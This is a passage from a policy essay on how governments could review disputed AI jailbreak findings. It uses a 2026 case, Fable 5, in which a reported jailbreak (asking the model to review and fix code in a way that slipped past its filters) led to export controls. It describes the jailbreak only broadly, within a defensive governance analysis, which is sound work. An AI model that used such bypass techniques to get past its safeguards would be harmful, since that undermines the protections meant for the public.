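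The June letter to Anthropic did worse than any of them. It gave no details of the danger and covered every foreign national in the world, and neither side has mentioned an expiry date. No outside body reviewed it quickly, and nobody appears to have had a duty to find out how much the bypass helped attackers. The FRONTIER Act would at least add a time limit and a hearing, though the hearing would not be before an outsider.

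### What is harder about AI

An interim measure works only if somebody can still stop the harm, so it cannot work for model weights that people have already downloaded. For open-weight models, any interim measure has to come before release, when even a small risk can justify a short delay.

Suppose, with the earlier numbers, that a dangerous model would do 600 units of harm a day for 100 days before defenders adapted, or 60,000 in total. Holding it back for a 10-day test would mean a loss of 200 units. If the test would reliably reveal the danger, the delay is worthwhile whenever p, the probability that the model is dangerous, is above 0.33%. That is a tenth of the threshold for suspending a model that the owner can switch off at any time.

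If officials learn from an informant that a foreign group is using a jailbreak, they can't safely tell the model's owner how they know. In some British cases involving secret evidence, a government law officer, usually the Attorney General, appoints a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who sees the evidence and argues for the excluded party. The advocate generally can't discuss the evidence with that party after seeing it, so may miss an innocent explanation the party could have given. However, much of the evidence about a jailbreak is about how the model behaves, and there is little reason to hide that from the owner.

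Temporary orders also tend to last. After the main US export control law expired in 2001, presidents kept the controls in force until 2018 by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year. An official who fears being blamed for an attack has little reason to let an order lapse. Each renewal should therefore require new evidence and approval from someone outside the official's department. Otherwise officials could keep a model offline indefinitely without completing the assessment that was supposed to justify the order.

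Orders that last only a short time can also escape review. An owner losing millions of dollars a day may accept whatever conditions the government sets, even if it would have won its case a month later. A ruling within five days would make it less costly to refuse.

### The national-security case for discretion

Some people would let the executive decide alone, even after the first few days. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1788 that one president can act with a speed and secrecy that a group can't match. In 1948 the US Supreme Court refused to review a president's decision about overseas air routes, partly because such decisions may rest on intelligence reports that judges don't have. Publishing the reasons for suspending a model could show attackers what to try. The government can lift a mistaken suspension, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a power grid. Voters can also remove a president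 who decides badly, but they can't remove a judge or a technical expert.

These arguments strongly support letting the executive act first, but they are weaker as arguments against a review afterwards, because the need for speed mostly disappears once the model is offline. American surveillance law already works this way. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent without a court order, but must apply to a special court within seven days. The court's judges regularly read secret evidence. But they usually hear only the government's side and have approved the great majority of applications. A court reviewing AI suspensions would therefore need to hear from the model's owner or an advocate as well.

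To hold the government accountable, voters also need to know why it acted, and even Dean Ball couldn't tell why it had imposed the June controls. If a court sees the secret evidence and upholds an order, voters have some reason to believe the official explanation.

Unreviewed discretion may also make the country less safe by discouraging people from reporting dangers. A company that has invested billions in a model's owner will hesitate to tell the government about a possible bypass if officials might shut the model down the next day with no appeal. The government would then lose the early warnings it needs to act quickly.

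The executive deserves some deference because it knows things about attackers that no judge or private laboratory can find out. A reviewer should usually accept its view of whether a hostile group has the skill and motive to use a jailbreak. But an independent tester with access to the model can check what the jailbreak makes the model do just as well as the executive can.

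## What procedure would a disputed AI safety finding need?

An interim measure gives everyone a few days to find out how dangerous a jailbreak is. The eight steps below, from the finder's first report to the end of the remedy, are one way to use that time. Most already exist in other fields. American law permits such a procedure but requires little of it.

### What American law requires

The US Constitution generally lets one body investigate a case and then judge it. In 1973 Wisconsin's medical board investigated Duane Larkin, a Milwaukee doctor, for suspected professional misconduct, then scheduled a hearing before itself on whether to suspend his licence. A lower court blocked the hearing because the board would be ruling on its own charges, but the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). The Court presumed that officials are honest, so someone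 who objects has to show more than the overlap of roles, for instance that an official has a financial stake in the outcome.

By then the Wisconsin board had changed its practice so that one member investigated each new case and the others had no contact with the investigation. The Constitution didn't require this, but a board of practising doctors managed it, so the Commerce Department probably can too.

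In the Administrative Procedure Act, Congress required more than the Constitution does. Besides keeping investigators out of decisions, section 554 requires an agency to tell the parties which facts and laws it relies on and to consider their evidence and settlement offers. The official who hears the evidence may not discuss a disputed fact privately with anyone. But the section, as published by the National Archives, has large gaps. It covers only hearings that another statute requires to be "on the record", and it exempts foreign affairs and decisions that "rest solely on inspections, tests, or elections". Rerunning a jailbreak is a test, so a government lawyer could argue that a suspension based on the rerun needs no such hearing.

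The Fable 5 restrictions were exempt from section 554 of the Administrative Procedure Act because they were export controls. A statute on AI findings would therefore have to require a hearing on the record and state that the separation of functions applies. The Administrative Conference of the United States doubted that the exemption in the previous export law needed to be so broad, because the Act already makes allowances for military and foreign affairs.

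How much process should come before the government acts? Courts usually start from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), about a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped. The Court weighed three things: what he stood to lose, how far extra safeguards would reduce the risk of a mistake, and what they would cost the government. It gave no formula, but an extra safeguard is roughly worth having if

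reduction in the risk of a mistake × harm from a mistake > cost of the safeguard

Suppose a needless suspension lasts 18 days and does users 20 units of harm a day, or 360 units in total. If testing the model first would cut the chance of a needless suspension from 40% to 15%, it would prevent 90 units of harm on average. Testing is worthwhile if its drawbacks, including any harm that attackers do in the meantime, total less than 90 units.

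Eldridge lost because the Court thought a written exchange was enough before the payments stopped. The decision to stop them depended mostly on medical reports, and he would get back pay if he won later. Jailbreak findings are technical too, so a written exchange may often be enough for them. But an AI company gets no equivalent of back pay after a mistaken suspension, which is a reason to give it a fuller chance to respond beforehand.

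The clearest American example of separate bodies is in workplace safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, inspects workplaces and issues citations. An employer has 15 working days to contest a citation before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which Congress made independent of the department. A judge hears the case first, and the commission's three members may then review the judge's decision.

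Judges at the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC) closed 1,753 cases in fiscal 2025, only 23 of them after a hearing, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Budget and Justification* (2026). So a right to a hearing need not lead to many hearings. But OSHRC aims to resolve most cases within a year to 20 months, which would be far too slow for a dispute over an AI model.

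### From the report to a severity opinion

The procedure would be too expensive to use for every jailbreak. Most findings should go to the owner through coordinated disclosure and end there. The procedure would start when the finder and the owner disagree about a potentially serious danger, or when the government wants a remedy that the owner refuses. To filter cases, officials could use three conditions that Gomez and colleagues suggest for escalating a danger before anyone has been hurt: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the harm it leads to. Officials could apply the second condition only loosely before an assessment.

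First, the finder files a written report that gives the prompts, the model version, the settings, the number of attempts and what counts as success, and declares the finder's interests. Software researchers already record most of this when they report a flaw. Without these details, people argue about different versions of the finding. For example, the risk analysis firm RANE's June report, *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), said the jailbreak had reportedly "enabled access to Mythos 5", while Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak exposed no abilities unique to that model.

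Second, the owner gets the report, the legal grounds and the proposed remedy on the same day. When Anthropic responded to the export controls on 12 June, it had to guess which document they were based on. Section 554 would have required the government to identify the document. Anthropic had reviewed a report it believed was the basis, and the technique in it essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws. If the finder is an employee, the notice can leave out her name, although the evidence may still reveal who she is.

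Third, an assessor chosen by neither side repeats the tests. The owner must keep the disputed version of the model and its filters, because a quick fix would otherwise destroy the evidence. The assessor needs many more runs than finders usually do. If a jailbreak works in 14 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. With 140 successes in 200 attempts, the range shrinks to between 63% and 76%. Similarly, Eldridge's benefits agency could send a claimant to an independent doctor when his own doctors disagreed.

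Fourth, the assessor writes a severity opinion. It should estimate how likely the finding is to lead to harm, compare the model with others, give a range and include any dissent. For example:

> The technique works in about 70% of attempts. Two older models do the same tasks as well, but neither can do the harder task we added. We put the chance of a serious attack within 30 days that would not otherwise happen at 5%, with a plausible range of 1% to 15%. One of our three members puts it at 20%.

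A decision-maker who would withdraw the model at 10% learns from this that the dissent matters and that a few more days of tests might settle it. She would learn neither from a rating of "moderate" alone. Scores can also hide a serious problem. When Gomez and colleagues tested a five-point severity scale on ten cases, two of the cases that regulators had treated as severe scored three in several categories but never four.

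An assessor who only gives an opinion can work faster than a court. In 1960 the U.S. Supreme Court let the Civil Rights Commission follow simpler procedures than a trial because the commission investigated and found facts but made no rulings. This reasoning would not apply if a high severity rating automatically took a model offline.

### From the opinion to a remedy

Fifth, the owner and the finder reply in writing, as countries do to a draft crash report. Both can correct mistakes, and the finder can object that the rating is too low. OSHA's rules give workers a similar right to contest how long their employer gets to fix a hazard.

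Sixth, a separate decision-maker chooses the remedy and publishes the reasons. If she departs from the assessor's estimate, she has to explain why, as the European Commission must when it departs from EFSA's opinion on genetically modified food. She also has to explain why a narrower measure wouldn't work, and she may rely only on evidence in the file. Under the U.S. Code, a party to a formal hearing can ask for a chance to rebut any important fact that the agency brings in from outside the record.

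The decision-maker should also give reasons for treating this model differently from similar ones. In a June commentary on the Fable 5 order, the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argued that if advanced cyber capability justified the order, other companies with such models should have received letters too. The government answered that no other model was as capable. That may be right, but an assessor could have checked whether it was.

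Seventh, the owner can appeal to someone outside the department. OSHRC is the obvious model, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss the members of a new AI commission, so federal judges would have to hear the final appeal. An appendix to a National Academies volume on the previous export law concluded that more court review would not endanger national security, provided judges ruled only on legal questions and not on foreign policy.

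Eighth, the decision states what would end the remedy. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter of 26 June that their talks had brought "significant progress", but a company can't test its fix against that phrase. A usable criterion might be that the technique and its obvious variations succeed less than 1% of the time. If an assessor makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail, she can be about 95% confident that the variations she tried meet this criterion. The decision should also limit how many harmless requests the fix may block. If the government refuses to lift the remedy, it should have to say why. The U.S. Code (2021) generally requires agencies to state their grounds briefly when they deny a request, but Congress exempted export controls from that rule as well.

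### Who picks the assessors and who pays them?

A fund that charges developers according to their revenue could pay assessors a flat fee, so that no developer could withhold money after a bad verdict. The Gujarat experiment supports both this and assigning assessors at random. OSHRC, with 51 positions, costs about $14.2 million a year. Ten developers could fund a body of that size for an average of $1.4 million each, though AI experts would probably cost more than labour lawyers.

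Random assignment can still produce a biased assessor. Suppose 12 laboratories qualify, with three leaning towards the owner, three towards the government and six towards neither. A random draw would pick a neutral laboratory half the time. The office could instead draw three and let each side reject one, as parties to an arbitration often do. The remaining laboratory would be neutral about 75% of the time. If the office drew five and let each side reject two, that would rise to about 91%. This works only if each side knows which laboratories lean against it, so the assessors would have to disclose their clients, investments and job offers.

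There may not be 12 such laboratories. Many people who can break a frontier model's safeguards have worked for its developer, hold shares in a competitor or hope to be hired by one of these companies. A ban on all ties would leave mostly people with too little experience. It would be better to bar anyone with a tie to a party in the case or to its direct rivals, and to disclose any other ties. Courts have an old "rule of necessity", which lets a judge with a conflict of interest hear a case if every other judge has the same conflict. An assessment office could have a similar exception, but someone other than the assessor should approve each use of it, and the reasons should be published. ACUS's *Recusal Rules for Administrative Adjudicators* (2018) points out that keeping biased people off a case also makes the public more willing to trust the result.

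The office could also save its most independent experts for the severity opinion. Rerunning prompts requires engineering skill but much less judgement, and a second laboratory can catch mistakes by repeating a sample. Government testers, universities and security firms could do these checks even if some had distant ties to the industry. If nobody neutral was available to judge severity, the office could appoint two people with opposite ties and publish both opinions.

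### Who has to prove what?

In a formal federal hearing, whoever wants an order normally has to prove the case for it. The government would therefore have to justify a suspension, and an owner who wanted it lifted early would have to show that the fix worked.

What the government has to prove matters more. It should have to show that the expected harm from the AI system probably exceeds the harm the remedy would cause. This test is much easier to meet when the possible harm is enormous, and harder to meet when a suspension would hurt millions of users. If the government instead had to show that a disaster was more likely than not, the law would be adopting the owner's 50% threshold from the earlier example, and a 20% risk could never justify a suspension, however terrible the disaster.

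A model's owner shouldn't gain by hiding evidence. If it withholds its logs or deletes the disputed version of the model, the decision-maker should be able to assume that the missing evidence would have been unfavourable to the owner. American courts often allow a similar inference against a party that deliberately destroys evidence.

### Evidence that not everyone may see

Some evidence is secret because disclosing it would reveal an intelligence source. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Two years later a federal appeals court applied the *Mathews* test and held that Ralls had a right to see and respond to the unclassified evidence behind the order. The court did not give Ralls access to the classified evidence. The case is probably the closest legal precedent for an AI suspension on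 national security grounds.

If the evidence were classified, the owner would need a summary of it, perhaps no more than "we believe that a foreign group has used this technique since 10 June". In American criminal trials, a judge can approve such a summary if it lets the defendant make substantially the same defence as the original would. Assessors with security clearances could read the original, but the executive grants clearances and courts rarely overrule it. An administration could delay a clearance to keep out an assessor it disliked. Congress could reduce this risk by having the whole pool of assessors cleared before any dispute, though an administration could still revoke a clearance later.

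Some evidence is dangerous because of what it contains. The assessor can keep a working jailbreak on computers with no outside connection and publish only how often it works and on what kinds of task. To prove later that nobody altered the report, the finder can publish a hash, a short code computed from the file that reveals practically nothing about its contents but changes if anyone edits it. But if a model writes instructions for a new pathogen, nobody should make the pathogen to test them, so the assessor's opinion on severity would remain uncertain.

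### Fable 5 under this procedure

The hypothetical timetable below assumes that the law, the assessors and their access were already in place in June 2026 and that everyone met the deadlines.

| Date | Step | What people would have known | What they could still have disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June | Amazon files its report; the government notifies Anthropic | Amazon's prompts, the code it used and its stake in Anthropic | Whether the result repeats and how much it matters |
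| Friday 12 June | Interim measure; draw of the assessor | The government's grounds, with a summary of any intelligence | Whether the measure is too broad or too narrow |
| Tuesday 16 June | Reproduction | How often the technique works, and whether weaker models can do Amazon's tasks | What else the technique could unlock |
| Thursday 18 June | Severity opinion | Results on harder tasks; whether similar prompts appear in Anthropic's logs | How likely skilled attackers are to build on the technique |
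| Monday 22 June | Replies | Each side's corrections and objections | How to read the remaining evidence |
| Wednesday 24 June | Decision | The remedy, the reasons and what would end it | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| By Wednesday 1 July | Appeal, if Anthropic files one | Whether the decision was lawful and had enough evidence | Whether it was wise |

The interim measure would have been the hardest choice. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic sent any request that the safeguards blocked to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A similar measure might have worked on 12 June, but because Amazon's technique had already got past the filters meant to recognise such requests, Anthropic might have had to redirect almost every request to review code. Programmers would have lost the new model for much of their work, while everyone else could have kept it. If the government had strong evidence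 that a hostile group was already using the technique, it could still have ordered a full suspension that evening.

By 16 June the assessor could have checked Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. If the claim had held up, the dispute would then have been about harder tasks, which an assessor with access to the model could have tried next.

The assessor could have used Anthropic's logs to check the report that a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days, so on 18 June it should still have had records going back to the launch nine days earlier. The assessor could have searched them for prompts similar to the jailbreak, and seen only the matches to protect other users' privacy. Finding none would have made the report less likely to be true but wouldn't have disproved it, because attackers might have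 disguised their requests.

The decision would have come 13 days after Amazon's report. The export controls ended 18 days after they began, so the procedure would not have been much faster, and it might not have ended in Anthropic's favour. An official who thought a 3% chance of an attack on the banking system was too high could have accepted every test result and still suspended the model. But Anthropic, Congress and the public would have known her reason and what Anthropic had to do to get the suspension lifted.

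### Who is responsible when several bodies share the work?

Critics of separation can reasonably object that everyone will blame someone else. Kessler did something similar when he told Congress that analysing the risk of Fable 5 was CAISI's job.

A worse example comes from workplace safety, where OSHRC went nearly two years without enough members to decide cases. Nearly three dozen cases were waiting by March 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unheard Worker Safety Appeals Loom If Review Panel Goes Dark* (2025), and the last commissioner left soon afterwards. Investigate Midwest's *Federal worker-safety commission has zero members as backlog grows* (2025) explains that the employer doesn't have to pay the fine or fix the hazard while a case is stuck. OSHA has done its part by issuing the citation, the employer can wait for a ruling, and the commission has no members to make one,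 so the workers still face the hazard.

More steps also mean more chances for delay. If each of eight steps has a 95% chance of finishing on time, independently of the others, all eight do so only 66% of the time.

The procedure therefore needs a rule for missed deadlines. OSHRC has one for part of its work. According to Mondaq, a judge's decision becomes final if no commissioner orders a review within 30 days, and the loser can then go to court. For AI, if the assessor is late, the decision-maker could act on the available evidence and say what was missing. If the decision-maker is late, the interim measure could lapse, unless the owner caused the delay by withholding something. Letting it lapse is risky when the danger is real, but an official who knows she will be blamed for the lapse has a strong reason to decide on time.

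A named person should also sign each document. If an attacker later uses a jailbreak that the procedure had cleared, investigators could then see whether the assessor missed something in the tests, whether the assessor underestimated the probability, or whether the estimate was correct and the official accepted too much risk. This is much harder to tell when one office does everything in private.

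Officials might still use the experts to avoid responsibility, as British ministers did when they assured the public that scientists considered beef safe. The severity opinion therefore shouldn't recommend a remedy. If it gives a 5% chance of a serious attack, an official still has to decide whether that is too high, and she can't claim that the assessor decided for her.
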